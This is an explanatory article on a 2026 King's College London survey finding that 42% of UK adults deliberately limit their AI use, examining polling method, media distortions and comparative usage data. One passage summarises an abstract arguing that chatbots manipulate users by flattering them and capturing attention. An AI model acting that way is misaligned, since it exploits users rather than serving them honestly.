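# The 2026 King's College London survey on UK concern about AI

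## What was the survey, and how did it reach the news?

*AI: the growing UK pushback* is a 2026 report on what adults in the United Kingdom think of artificial intelligence (AI) and why some hold back from using it. Its main findings come from a survey of 2,055 people, of whom 42% said they deliberately limit their use of AI. While 52% thought AI has more risks than benefits, 34% thought the opposite. Most (70%) thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI.

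### Who did what

The Digital Futures Institute at King's College London and Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a national research programme, published the report on 10 July 2026, along with a press release from King's, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). The projects in RAi UK's *UK RAi Annual Report 2025* (2025) range from AI in music to accountability for AI in policing.

The report has four authors. Kate Devlin is professor of AI and society at King's and heads the Digital Futures Institute. Jack Stilgoe is professor of science and technology policy at University College London (UCL). Dylan Orchard and Oriane Peter work at King's. Devlin and Stilgoe also help run RAi UK, the programme they wrote the report for.

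Deltapoll, a commercial polling firm, asked the questions. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) dates the fieldwork to 12–15 June 2026. Respondents could also add comments in their own words, and *The Imminent Burst* (2026), an article in the King's student newspaper, Roar News, includes a few of them. One person wrote, "We just don't know what's real or not anymore." Another uses AI every day and wishes it did not exist. Comments like the second show that someone can use AI regularly and still oppose it, which percentages don't show. But nobody outside the team can tell how typical the published comments are.

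The report also draws on a roundtable that King's hosted on 24 February 2026, nearly four months before the poll, under the heading "AI: friction, rejection, and resistance". A discussion can uncover reasons for refusing AI that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire, but it cannot show how common they are, and the percentages all come from Deltapoll. The heading shows that the authors were already considering refusal before the polling began. This doesn't distort anyone's answers, but it may help explain why the report has "pushback" in its title even though 58% did not say they limit their use.

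Neither King's nor RAi UK states in its summary whether people answered online, by phone or face to face, or how Deltapoll adjusted the answers to match the population. The survey was most likely online. Two thousand interviews over a long weekend would be hard to do by telephone, and What UK Thinks, a website that catalogues British polls, lists another Deltapoll poll, of 3,353 adults for the Daily Mirror from 26 April to 1 May 2026, as online. The Daily Mirror poll is only indirect evidence of how Deltapoll ran this survey.

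The missing note could be short. For a King's College London poll on AI in healthcare, the firm Focaldata surveyed 2,093 adults between 24 and 30 March 2026. In two sentences, the report gives the dates, says that Focaldata used an online panel, and lists the traits used to weight the answers (age, gender, region and vote at the 2024 general election). That is enough for an outsider to make a first check.

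### How a poll of this kind works

Most polls in the news use an *online panel*, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys over the internet. The pollster invites some of them and closes the survey when enough have answered. Because any adult can join, nobody knows how likely a given person was to be included. A *probability panel* avoids this problem because the research organisation picks people at random from the population and then asks them to join.

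The research institute NatCen used a probability panel for its own study of attitudes to AI. It invited 5,650 panel members and 3,513 completed the survey (a 62% response rate), including 222 by phone. The phone responses matter in a study of AI because people who don't use the internet cannot join an online-only panel.

No panel matches the country exactly, so pollsters use *weighting*, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and region. For example, in a January 2026 survey on AI by the polling company Verian (2026), the 103 respondents in the youngest age group counted as 150 people after weighting, or about 1.46 each. The 288 respondents in the fourth of the six age groups counted as 220, or about 0.76 each.

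To match several traits at once, the polling firm Public First uses a method called "raking" (Walkden, 2026, *New Polling for Google UK*). The pollster adjusts the weights until age and gender are right, then adjusts them for region, which slightly disturbs the age balance, and then for social grade, which disturbs both earlier adjustments. The pollster repeats these steps, and the errors shrink each round until every trait fits.

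Weighting can correct a sample only for the traits it uses, such as age and region. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and region, counting the young or the Welsh more heavily will not fix that. This matters here because ease with technology is close to what the survey set out to measure. The direction of the error is unclear, since people comfortable with technology may feel less need to limit their use of AI, but they also use it more and so have more room to cut back.

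A percentage's *base* is the group it is a percentage of. The base for the 42% is presumably all 2,055 adults, which makes about 863 people. The base for some other figures is less clear. King's reported that 29% gave data privacy, security and compliance as a reason for limiting their use, but the press release does not specify whether that means 29% of all adults (about 596 people) or 29% of only those who limit their use (about 250 people, or 12% of the whole sample).

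The *margin of error* measures how far chance alone could have moved a percentage, given that Deltapoll asked 2,055 people and not every adult in the country. The reasoning goes like this. Score each person who limits their use as 1 and everyone else as 0. If the true share in the population is *p*, the variance of a single score (a measure of its spread) is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's percentage and the true one. About 95 random samples in 100 land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, which gives the usual formula:

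margin of error = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The 42% figure, from a sample of 2,055 people, has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 40% to 44%. The margin is calculated as 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 2,055) ≈ 0.0213.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a pollster needs four times as many people to halve it. Figures for parts of the sample are therefore much less precise than figures for the whole. Among 300 people, a result of 42% would have a margin of 5.6 points. King's and RAi UK both make claims about generational differences, but neither gives the number of respondents in each generation in its summary.

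Two points is also a best-case estimate of the uncertainty. The formula assumes a simple random sample in which every answer counts equally. Weighting breaks the second assumption, because when a few people count for more, the result depends more on whom the pollster happened to reach. A standard approximation divides the square of the sum of everyone's weights by the sum of the squared weights to give the equivalent number of equally weighted answers. For the age groups in Verian's table, 1,427 answers are equivalent to about 1,375. This loss is small, but weighting on further traits can add to it. If weighting made Deltapoll's 2,055 answers equivalent to only 1,400, the margin on the 42% would grow from 2.1 points to 2.6.

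The formula also leaves out the wording of the question. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked adults in Great Britain about their perceptions of AI in June 2026, it first showed them a definition of AI as a technology that can learn to perform tasks by processing large amounts of data. People who have just read that may think of more than chatbots when they answer. The choice of answers matters too. Deltapoll's 52% and 34% leave 14% of people for every other answer. Offering "about equal" as an option may draw in some people who lean only slightly one way, and it would not take many of them to bring the 52% on the side of risk below half. Neither King's nor RAi UK prints the full question in its summary, so readers cannot tell from the summaries whether Deltapoll's respondents saw a definition or a middle option.

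*What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion research from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cautions that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling methods and timing. The margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not these other sources of error.

### From press release to news story

The first coverage came within weeks, when the Spanish science news agency SINC ran *El 42 % de las personas ya limita el uso de la IA* ("42% of people already limit their use of AI") in July. SINC kept the word "deliberately", which later stories dropped, but it dated the survey to 2025. It may have misread King's statement that the report "surveyed 2055 adults", since 2055 looks like a year without a comma.

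Roar News followed with an article on 17 July. The article contains quotations that appear in neither institution's summary, so its writer had probably read the full report. It also made a common mistake in writing that the share of people who see more risks than benefits had risen "by 4%". The share rose from 48% to 52%, which is an increase of 4 percentage points, or about 8% in relative terms.

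The story spread further in early August, when the German press agency dpa covered it. Al Bayan's *دراسة* (2026), published in Dubai on the morning of 2 August, ran dpa's text in Arabic under a headline that means "Study: growing concern over the use of artificial intelligence". Al Bayan's *هل انتهى "عصر الانبهار" بالذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), or "Is the 'age of fascination' with AI over?", repeated the story six hours later. Emarat Al Youm's *دراسة* (2026), from another Emirati newspaper, carried it the next day and kept "in the United Kingdom" in the headline. Two English versions match the Arabic closely: Al Jundi's *Study Finds Growing Public Concern Over Artificial Intelligence*, from an Emirati magazine, and Ajel News' *Study finds rising concerns over AI and declining user trust in UK* (2026), a shorter version from a Saudi site.

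Several things had changed on the way from London. The table sets the press release beside the agency story in Al Jundi's English.

| Subject | King's College London, 10 July | dpa story, as in Al Jundi |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting use | 42% "deliberately limit the amount of AI they use" | 42% "have begun limiting their use of AI chatbots" |
| Risk | 52% think AI "has more risks than benefits" | More than half believe AI "poses significant risks" |
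| Trend | Change since October 2023 | Change since "the previous survey" |
| Co-publisher | Responsible AI UK | "the UK AI organisation" |
| Jack Stilgoe's university | UCL | King's |
| Stilgoe's finding | "even the people who use it most are ambivalent" | The strongest supporters "are now among its most cautious users" |
| Kate Devlin's demand | "meaningful ways to consent" | "meaningful safeguards and effective mechanisms" |

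Al Bayan, Al Jundi and Ajel News all use "begun" to limit, mention the mysterious UK organisation and give the wrong university for Stilgoe. Three newsrooms are unlikely to have made the same mistakes separately, so the mistakes almost certainly came from dpa's text, or at least from its Arabic version.

The word "begun" changes the finding most. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023, disliked it and has avoided most AI tools since may well say that they deliberately limit their use, and would then be counted in the 42% without having recently begun to do so. To find out how many people have started limiting their use, a pollster would have to ask when they started, or ask comparable samples the same question at two dates. The word "chatbots" also narrows the finding, since AI use can include image generators or the tools inside office software.

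King's was partly to blame for dpa's wording. It put "as popularity starts to wane" in its own headline and opened the release by stating that people are "increasingly choosing to limit or reject" AI tools. Yet the only comparison over time in the release concerns the risk-benefit question. A journalist who read the first two lines and then the 42% could easily write "begun", though in using that word dpa turned a loose suggestion into a definite claim.

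The change from "more risks than benefits" to "significant risks" is easier to miss. A patient may want an operation with significant risks because the benefits are larger, or refuse a cosmetic treatment with small risks because the benefits are smaller still. Deltapoll's respondents compared AI's risks with its benefits, but dpa's summary reported only the size of the risks. Further down, dpa gave the comparison correctly, with the 52% and 34% figures. Ajel News used only the correct version.

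Stilgoe had said that the people who *use* AI most are ambivalent, meaning that they have mixed feelings, but dpa reported that the people who *support* it most are hesitant. The changed wording suggests that enthusiasts are losing heart, which fits dpa's opening claim that even supporters have begun to cut down or have stopped altogether. King's did report that some people who are positive about AI limit their use, but its release has no figure for people who stopped.

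The agency story lost some of the meaning of Devlin's quotation. She had described consent as including the ability to choose when AI is applied and to opt out where it matters. The story kept most of this, but Devlin had called for companies to ask people's permission, and they can offer the "safeguards" in the story without doing so.

The press release made one claim more strongly than the RAi UK page did. On that page, Devlin and colleagues write that rejecting AI is "not simply due to lack of skills", which allows that skills play some part. The press release states flatly that when people choose not to use AI, "it isn't because they lack the skills", and the agency story repeats this more or less faithfully. Roar News, however, lists not knowing how to write good prompts among the common reasons for rejecting AI, alongside tools that do not work as people would like. Only the RAi UK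 wording fits comfortably with that.

In Al Bayan's text, the dpa report opens with mounting fears over privacy violations, job losses and so-called "rogue" chatbots, then turns to the growing opposition to AI. A reader would naturally take all three fears for findings of the survey. Emarat Al Youm dropped the word "rogue", so its version refers to fears of "so-called chatbots". Of the three fears, only privacy appears in the published summaries among the main reasons for limiting use; the second most common reason is a preference for working the way one already does. The agency appears to have added job losses and rogue chatbots as background, as it did with a later passage on record stock markets and unworried technology executives.

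Deltapoll may still have asked about jobs or misbehaving chatbots. The summary names only the top two reasons, so either worry could rank lower on the same list or appear in a different question. Roar News names security and the spread of AI as respondents' biggest concerns, which weakly suggests that jobs and chatbots were minor ones. Other polls do show fear for jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that, in a separate survey two months earlier, six in ten people in the UK thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates.

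## What does it mean that 42% limit their use of AI?

King's College London only paraphrases the survey question in its summary, so it is unclear whether the 42% who "deliberately limit" their use of AI answered yes to a yes-or-no question, agreed with a statement, or chose a point on a scale.

The share of people who say they limit their AI use could depend heavily on the question's wording. City AM's *Working Brits are struggling to keep up with AI* reports a Henley Business School survey in which nearly two-thirds of AI users said they sometimes choose not to use AI tools even when they have them. Someone who uses a chatbot all day but writes their own birthday cards would count. "Deliberately limit" sounds more demanding, but if Deltapoll offered an answer such as "yes, a little" and King's counted it towards the 42%, the two questions would be more alike than their wording suggests.

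### Limiting, cutting back, stopping and never starting

People who limit their use of AI use it less than they could, but not necessarily less than before. For example, a teacher who tried AI about once a month in 2024 and now uses it every day, but never for pupils' reports, is limiting her use even though she uses AI far more often.

The evidence suggests that far fewer than 42% of people have stopped using AI, though some coverage read the figure that way. Agencia SINC opened its story by explaining why the public "está dejando de usar" ("is giving up") AI. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 32% of workers said they use AI for their current job and a further 6% said they used to but no longer do. About one in six of those who had ever used AI in their current job had therefore stopped (6 out of 38). YouGov asked only workers, and only about their jobs,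 so its 6% is not a subset of Deltapoll's 42%. Still, if most of the 42% had given up AI, YouGov should have found many more workers who had stopped.

It is harder to tell whether the 42% includes people who have never used AI. In June 2026, the month of Deltapoll's survey, the ONS found that 33% of adults in Great Britain had not knowingly used AI in the past 12 months. Some of them may have tried it earlier, but most have probably never knowingly used it. If Deltapoll asked such people whether they limit their use, those who avoid AI on principle might say yes, while those who have never had a reason to try it might say no.

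If none of the 33% who are non-users counted as limiting their use, then all of the 42% are AI users, and they make up 63% of users (42 out of 67). If all of the 33% counted, only 9% of adults are users who limit their use, or about 13% of users. These bounds are rough because the two surveys differ in wording and coverage. The low end is unlikely because King's found that Gen Z are more likely than older generations both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

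The 42% also cannot support the word "begun" in dpa's story. Suppose Deltapoll had asked the same question in June 2024. An answer of 30% then would mean that limiting had spread, 42% would mean no change, and 55% would mean that people were relaxing. The 2026 result fits all three. Every year some people start to limit their use and others drop their limits, so that

share limiting now = share limiting a year ago + share who started − share who gave up their limits.

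Deltapoll measured only the share of people who limit their use now. If 40% did so a year earlier, the rise to 42% could come from 2% starting and nobody stopping, or from 15% starting and 13% stopping. The first would be a slow drift, and the second would mean many people were experimenting, some by starting to limit their use and others by stopping. Surveying new respondents would show only the net change of 2 points, but surveying the same people again would distinguish the two cases.

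Even a proven rise would need careful reading, because the more people use AI, the more people have some use to limit. Imagine that 40 adults in every 100 used AI in 2023 and half of them limited it, which makes 20. By 2026, 70 use it and 60% of them limit it, which makes 42. The number who limit their use has more than doubled, yet the number who use AI *without* limits has also grown, from 20 to 28. A newspaper could truthfully report either trend. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 42.)

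TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports that heavy daily use of chatbots fell 31% in a year, according to a survey by the site's parent company, Future. The fall doesn't prove that people deliberately limited their use, since people also use chatbots less when they get bored of them.

### Why people limit their use

In Deltapoll's survey, the top two reasons for limiting AI use were data privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for keeping current ways of working (22%). Neither summary lists the other reasons. It is also unclear which group these percentages are based on, so the table shows the figures for both likely cases.

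| Reason | If the base is people who limit their use | If the base is all adults, but only those who limit their use gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy, security and compliance | 29% of those who limit, or 12% of all adults | 69% of those who limit, or 29% of all adults |
| Keeping to current ways of working | 22% of those who limit, or 9% of all adults | 52% of those who limit, or 22% of all adults |

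If the right-hand column is correct, Deltapoll must have let people choose more than one reason, because 69% and 52% add up to 121%. The left-hand column is compatible with either one reason or several. A third possibility is that Deltapoll gave the list to everybody, including people who don't limit their use. In that case 29% is a share of all adults, and we would need Deltapoll's tables to work out the share among those who limit their use.

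The left-hand column seems likelier. A percentage attached to "the most common reason chosen for limiting use" would normally refer to the people who limit their use, and the 69% in the right-hand column would be very high compared with a similar American survey. However, King's wrote that people limit their use "largely" because of privacy and security concerns, which fits the right-hand column better. In the left-hand column, only 29% of those who limit their use chose this reason, so "largely" would be an overstatement.

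The order of the two reasons is fairly reliable whichever base the percentages use. With the smaller base of about 863 people, the 7-point gap between 29% and 22% has a margin of error of at most 4.7 points. Even if weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 590, the margin would be about 5.7 points, still less than the gap.

The American survey may also help fill in the missing part of the list. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and Kemp reported in *AI in the Workplace* why some of them seldom or never use the AI tools their employers provide. Two of the reasons were "concerns about data privacy, security and compliance" and "a preference to keep doing work the way it is currently done". The King's survey lists the same two reasons in almost the same words. The phrases are specific enough that two teams are unlikely to have written them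 independently, so the King's researchers or Deltapoll probably adapted Gallup's list, or both lists came from the same earlier source.

The employees Gallup surveyed could give several reasons. The table combines Kemp's figures with two rounded figures for non-users from *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press report on the same survey.

| Reason, among US employees with AI available at work | Do not use it | Use it infrequently |
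|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the current way | 46% | 36% |
| Data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |
| Have tried AI at work and found it unhelpful | About 25% | No figure |
| Do not feel prepared to use AI effectively | About 20% | No figure |

If Deltapoll offered similar answers, then ethical opposition, doubts about usefulness and feeling unprepared each scored no more than 22%, because otherwise one of them would have come second. Ethical opposition would therefore be at least 7 points behind privacy in the UK, whereas the two were level among Gallup's non-users.

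A list of reasons written for the workplace would also suit a survey of all adults poorly. The option of preferring to keep doing your work the way you do now doesn't apply to a pensioner who avoids chatbots, so she may have had to pick another reason or none. The 22% may therefore understate how many people just like things as they are. Future's respondents, who were explaining why they avoid AI generally, mentioned a preference for human contact and a fear of becoming too dependent, neither of which has an obvious place in Gallup's list.

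### What "compliance" adds

*Compliance* means following rules, such as data protection law, a professional code or an employer's policy. A nurse who keeps patients' details out of ChatGPT because her hospital forbids it could choose "data privacy, security and compliance" without objecting to AI. A man who refuses to let a technology company have his medical history could choose the same answer. The nurse's employer set her limit, which would disappear if the hospital changed its policy, while the man set his own. Deltapoll's answer combines the two kinds of limit, so the 29% cannot be split between them.

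Commenting on the findings, Kate Devlin told employers and technology companies that people are anxious about AI tools because they worry about security and privacy. She didn't mention compliance, which was also part of the answer that the 29% chose. Her description may well be true of most of them, but it makes their reason sound more personal than the survey's wording does.

Firm rules on AI seem far from universal in British workplaces. YouGov found that 71% of British workers who use AI at work use tools that their employer neither requires nor prohibits, and 11% use tools that their company would frown on or has banned. These figures leave out workers who obey a ban by not using AI, so they cannot show how common bans are. In Henley's survey, 60% of workers either had no guidance on AI at work or were unsure whether they had any. Without clear guidance, a careful employee may guess at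 the rules and limit her own use for fear of breaking them.

### Do people who avoid AI lack the skills?

King's says flatly, and RAi UK more mildly, that skills are not the problem. The best support for this is Devlin and colleagues' finding that Gen Z are "overwhelmingly confident" in their ability to use AI, yet more likely to limit their use of it. Confident people can still be bad at something, but they are unlikely to hold back because they feel unable.

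Among adults as a whole, a lack of skill seems to be a secondary reason for limiting AI use, but one that still affects many people. About two in ten non-users in Gallup's survey said they did not feel prepared to use AI effectively. In the UK, the technology news site DIGIT reported on polling by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants the country to adopt AI faster. In that polling, 25% named uncertainty about how to use AI tools as a barrier, behind a lack of trust (38%), privacy and data security (32%) and ethics (28%). Deltapoll's results are consistent with this, since as many as 22% could have chosen a lack of skill without it reaching the top two reasons.

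Roar News credited its claim that people "commonly" reject AI because of unsatisfactory tools or poor prompts to "the study", which could mean either the survey or the February roundtable. The two causes resemble two of Gallup's answers, that AI was unhelpful when tried and that the person feels unprepared, so they could come from lower down Deltapoll's list. But Roar News added that people reject AI for these reasons "instead of as a direct political act", which sounds more like a remark from an academic seminar than a poll answer. If the claim came from the roundtable, "commonly" is based on the participants' impressions.

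Users also have trouble telling a bad tool from a bad prompt. O'Brien and Sanders interviewed Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana who uses ChatGPT to make her emails more diplomatic. She has also tried AI for legal research, including products built for lawyers, and finds that it makes things up. She blames the tools, but also expects other lawyers to get false citations because they are "not using the right prompts". Someone who gives up on AI research after receiving a made-up court case could tell a pollster that the tool is unreliable or that they don't know how to use it, and would be partly right either way. Surveys that offer these as separate reasons depend on people correctly identifying why the AI failed.

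### Is "pushback" the right word?

Some of the people who limit their use are positive about AI, but King's doesn't say how many. Since 29% of adults are positive about AI and 42% limit their use, the overlap could be anything from almost nobody to 29% of adults. But 52% think AI has more risks than benefits and only 42% limit their use, so at least 10% of adults must see more risks than benefits and still not limit their use. A good number of people therefore either dislike AI or limit their use of it, but not both. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October 2026, fits this. It found that half of Britons use AI every week despite widespread worries about privacy and trust.

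People can like AI and still limit their use of it. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, uses AI every week for mundane tasks. When colleagues told her it could put together her PowerPoint slides, she decided to keep making her own, because she had taken time to learn how and didn't need help. She could reasonably tell Deltapoll that she deliberately limits her use, but it would be a stretch to call her part of a pushback against AI.

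Doubts about reliability can also lead keen users to limit their use of AI. In the Tony Blair Institute's polling, trust in AI-generated content was a major concern even among people who use AI weekly. Someone who likes AI for drafting but doesn't trust it with facts will naturally use it for one and not the other. In a survey by Keiichi Nakata, who directs AI research at Henley's World of Work Institute, nearly two-thirds of AI users sometimes choose not to use it. "Employees are not rejecting AI," he told City AM. He thought they were struggling with the pace of change and a lack of support.

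The London team had a different starting point. In its invitation to the February roundtable, RAi UK wrote of a "backlash" and "pushback", and cited a poll by the communications firm Edelman in which 46% of UK respondents said they reject AI. That is more than the 42% who told Deltapoll they limit their use. If both polls are about right, some people who "reject" AI do not limit their use of it. Edelman's respondents were probably expressing an opinion about AI more than describing how they behave.

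Orchard, who co-wrote the report, has a theory of resistance that would include many more people. In the conference abstract *Faux-Social LLMs and the Resistance of Rejection*, he argues that chatbots manipulate users by capturing their attention and flattering them. He regards the discomfort users feel when they notice this as an "embryonic form of everyday resistance", which may later lead them to ignore algorithmic advice or seek out people instead. On this view somebody can resist without joining a campaign or complaining to anyone, but they must still recognise that something is being done to them. A man who keeps his bank details out of a chatbot because he worries about what the company will do with them might qualify. The theory excludes an office manager who has always written her own minutes and sees no reason to change, and a preference like hers was the second most common reason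 in the survey.

In *AI refusal*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Cultural Geographies*, Lynch and Dekeyser (2026) ask what exactly people refuse when they refuse AI. Some of the 42% may be refusing a particular company, the use of AI for one task, or a manager's instruction to use it. Only people who object to the technology itself, or to how companies and governments are imposing it, are pushing back against AI in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The survey surely includes people like that, and the person who uses AI daily and wishes it did not exist sounds like one of them. But if Deltapoll offered ethical opposition as a reason, no more than 22% chose it.

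Devlin's comment on the results doesn't quite match the title of her report. She said attitudes "are not split between a clear 'pro' and 'anti' AI" and that many people hold both opinions at once. "Caution" would describe the 42% better than "pushback", because it covers the nurse and the man with the bank details as well as some of the objectors. It is still a little strong for someone who limits her use just because she enjoys making her own slides.

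Follow-up questions could separate these groups. Deltapoll might ask people who limit their use whether they would use AI more if it kept everything they typed private. Those with practical worries about their data would tend to say yes. Those who are happy with the way they work now and those who oppose AI on principle would mostly say no. To tell these two groups apart, Deltapoll would also have to ask whether they mind other people using AI.

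## Are people in the UK using AI less?

People in the UK are probably not using AI less. About half of Britons now use AI every week, and the number of people in the UK who visit AI websites and apps each month grew by 6 million between July 2025 and April 2026. The phrase "starts to wane" in the King's College London headline about popularity fits attitudes better than behaviour. The main evidence of a decline is Future's finding that heavy use of chatbots fell by almost a third in a year.

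### What counts as using AI?

A *large language model* is an AI system that learns from text and can answer a prompt in ordinary language. NatCen's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama as examples. Most people use these models through a chatbot. *Generative AI* is a wider term that also covers tools that make images, video or music. "AI" is wider still, and the definition that the ONS shows its respondents includes Alexa, film recommendations and the software that unlocks a phone by recognising a face.

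Estimates of AI use can vary a lot depending on the term a survey uses. Ipsos surveyed 1,189 adults in early 2024 for *AI skills for life and work*, a UK government publication. The survey found that 73% had used AI in the past month, counting tools such as predictive text, but only 38% expected to use a generative AI chatbot monthly.

What people use AI for also matters. Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* covers a 2026 YouGov study of how people look things up, which found that almost a third of online searchers in Great Britain had used an AI assistant or chatbot in the past 30 days. Yet in October YouGov reported that half of Britons use AI every week. Someone who uses a chatbot to edit emails but Google for every search would count towards the half, but perhaps not towards the third.

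### The UK figures

The lowest figure still cited is 40%, the share of the public who had ever used a large language model. It comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute in 2024/25. The BBC's *Generative AI and Audiences* found that 58% of people had ever used generative AI and 35% used it weekly. Readers may mistake these for 2026 figures because the BBC published them in February 2026, but Ipsos did the survey in April and May 2025. A few weeks later, Ipsos ran the survey for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, which found that more than half of adults had used generative AI in the past 12 months.

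The best single figure comes from an official survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), in which 59% of 30,698 respondents had used generative AI in the previous three months. DSIT wrote to randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026 and let people answer online or on paper. Among the users who answered online, 75% used generative AI at least once a week and 35% at least daily, which works out at about 44% and 21% of all adults. The survey's weak point is that only about one in five adults at those addresses replied.

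Three smaller surveys ran in December 2025, midway through DSIT's fieldwork. Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) reports that 69% used AI tools for at least one purpose. YouGov found that 37% never used AI, so up to 63% did. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that 93% had used a chatbot at least once.

| Fieldwork | Survey | Sample | Wording | Result |
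|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | UK public, nationally representative | Ever used a large language model | 40% |
| April–May 2025 | BBC and Ipsos | 2,000 UK adults aged 16–75, online | Generative AI tools | 58% ever, 35% weekly |
| 30 May–4 June 2025 | Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos | 3,727 UK adults | Generative AI in the past 12 months | More than half |
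| November 2025–March 2026 | DSIT | 30,698 UK adults, random addresses | Generative AI in the past three months | 59% (about 44% weekly) |
| December 2025 | Verian | 1,427 adults in Great Britain, random-sample panel | AI tools, at least one purpose | 69% (21% daily) |
| December 2025 | YouGov | UK adults | How often they use AI | 34% "frequently", 37% never |
| December 2025 | Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, volunteers online | Ever used an AI chatbot | 93% (about 68% weekly) |
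| June 2026 | ONS | 3,510 adults in Great Britain | Knowingly used AI in the past 12 months | 33% had not |
| October 2026 | YouGov | Britons | Use AI every week | Half |

### Which figures can be compared?

Surveys from a single winter put the share of AI users at 59%, 63%, 69% and 93%. Actual use can't have varied that much, so nearly all of the spread must come from how the researchers asked and whom they reached. Part of the gap between 59% and 93% arises because DSIT asked about use in the past three months, while Enock and Margetts asked whether people had ever used AI.

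The sample probably matters more. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members join studies on a first-come, first-served basis. Their respondents matched the UK population on age, gender and region, but 59% had a degree and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. Enock and Margetts warn that their figures for overall use are unlikely to represent the population, and they offer their findings more as evidence of how people use chatbots than of how many do.

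AI use surely grew between the two surveys, but the 18-point difference between the 40% and the 58% doesn't show by how much. Enock and Margetts write that use had "increased to 58%", but the 40% refers to large language models and the 58% to generative AI of any kind. The BBC's survey also left out everyone over 75. DSIT found that only 18% of people aged 75 to 84 and 8% of those aged 85 or over had recently used generative AI, so leaving them out raises the average.

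The weekly figures are more useful: 35% in spring 2025, about 44% the following winter, and half in October 2026. The rise from 35% to 44% is probably real. The 35% comes from an online survey with no one over 75, which should overstate use if anything, and DSIT's winter figure was still higher.

The rise from 44% to a half is less certain. YouGov asked about "AI", which respondents may have taken to include more than generative AI, and it used an online panel. Together, those differences could easily account for the six points. YouGov's result is compatible with a small fall in use since the winter, but not with a collapse.

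Asking the same question twice is a better way to measure change. The Reuters Institute did this in 2024 and 2025 in six countries, including the UK, for its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). On average across the six countries, the share of people who had ever used generative AI rose from 40% to 61%, and the share who used it weekly rose from 18% to 34%.

The BBC reports that weekly use rose even faster in the UK, from one in ten adults in January 2024 to 35% in spring 2025. The share of adults who had heard of generative AI also rose between the two surveys, from 50% to 98%. That jump is so large that the wording may have changed, so the comparison needs some caution. In the 2025 survey, 60% of users also said they were using generative AI more than they had a year earlier.

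### What website traffic shows

Traffic data avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on people remembering what they used or knowing what to call it. *AI Usage Statistics* (2025), which the advertising trade body IAB UK keeps updating, takes its figures from an Ipsos service that tracks which websites and apps people aged 15 and over use.

| Month | People in the UK who used AI tools |
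|---|---|
| July 2025 | 20.2 million |
| September 2025 | 21.1 million |
| October 2025 | 22.5 million |
| January 2026 | 24 million |
| April 2026 | 26.4 million |

Audience growth has slowed, from 112% in the year to July 2025 to 31% in the nine months to April 2026. But the audience grew by 2.4 million between January and April, up from 1.5 million in the previous three months, so there is no sign of a peak.

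These numbers fit the surveys reasonably well. According to the BBC, the 13.1 million people who used OpenAI's services in April 2025 were more than a quarter of UK internet users, so the UK had at most about 52 million. If that number has barely changed, 26.4 million is at least half of them.

The true total is probably higher, because IAB UK leaves out AI inside other products, such as Google Search and WhatsApp, as well as the Gemini and Copilot apps on iPhones. The series ends in April 2026, two months before Deltapoll's survey, so it doesn't show any change since then. It also counts someone who opens ChatGPT once a month the same as someone who has it open all day, so heavy users could halve their use without changing the total.

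### Has heavy use fallen?

TechRadar reports that 14% of the 1,008 respondents to Future's survey were heavy users, meaning they used a chatbot "several times a day". That share was 31% lower than a year earlier in relative terms, so it must have fallen about six points, from about 20%. If the earlier sample was of similar size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

TechRadar does not give the respondents' country, which could matter for the trend as well as the level of use. TechRadar's *A third of people say they're now using generative AI daily* describes an earlier Future survey, in which 40% of people in the UK and 34% in the US used generative AI at least daily. If that survey was the baseline, a new sample with a larger share of Americans would show a decline even if nobody had changed their habits.

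The share of respondents who read Future's publications could also have changed. Among those readers, 21% were heavy users, about twice the rate among everyone else. But this can't easily account for the whole fall, because at those rates the earlier sample would have had to consist almost entirely of Future readers for 20% of it to be heavy users.

The number of heavy users can fall while the total number of users rises. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 20 used a chatbot five times a day last year, 20 used one once a day and 60 never used one. Since then, six of the heavy users have cut down to once a day and 20 of the non-users have started using one once a day, so there are now 14 heavy users but 60 users in total. Twelve of the new users refuse to type in anything private.

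| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Five times a day | 20 | 14 |
| Once a day | 20 | 46 |
| Never | 60 | 40 |
| All users | 40 | 60 |
| Total uses per day | 120 | 116 |

Heavy use has fallen by 30%, about as much as in Future's survey, while the number of users has grown by half. A pollster who asked about limiting AI use would find at least 18 people who limit theirs: the six who cut down and the 12 careful newcomers. Only the six use AI less than they did. Total use has also fallen slightly, so a company that counted conversations would report a small decline, while one that counted customers would report a large increase.

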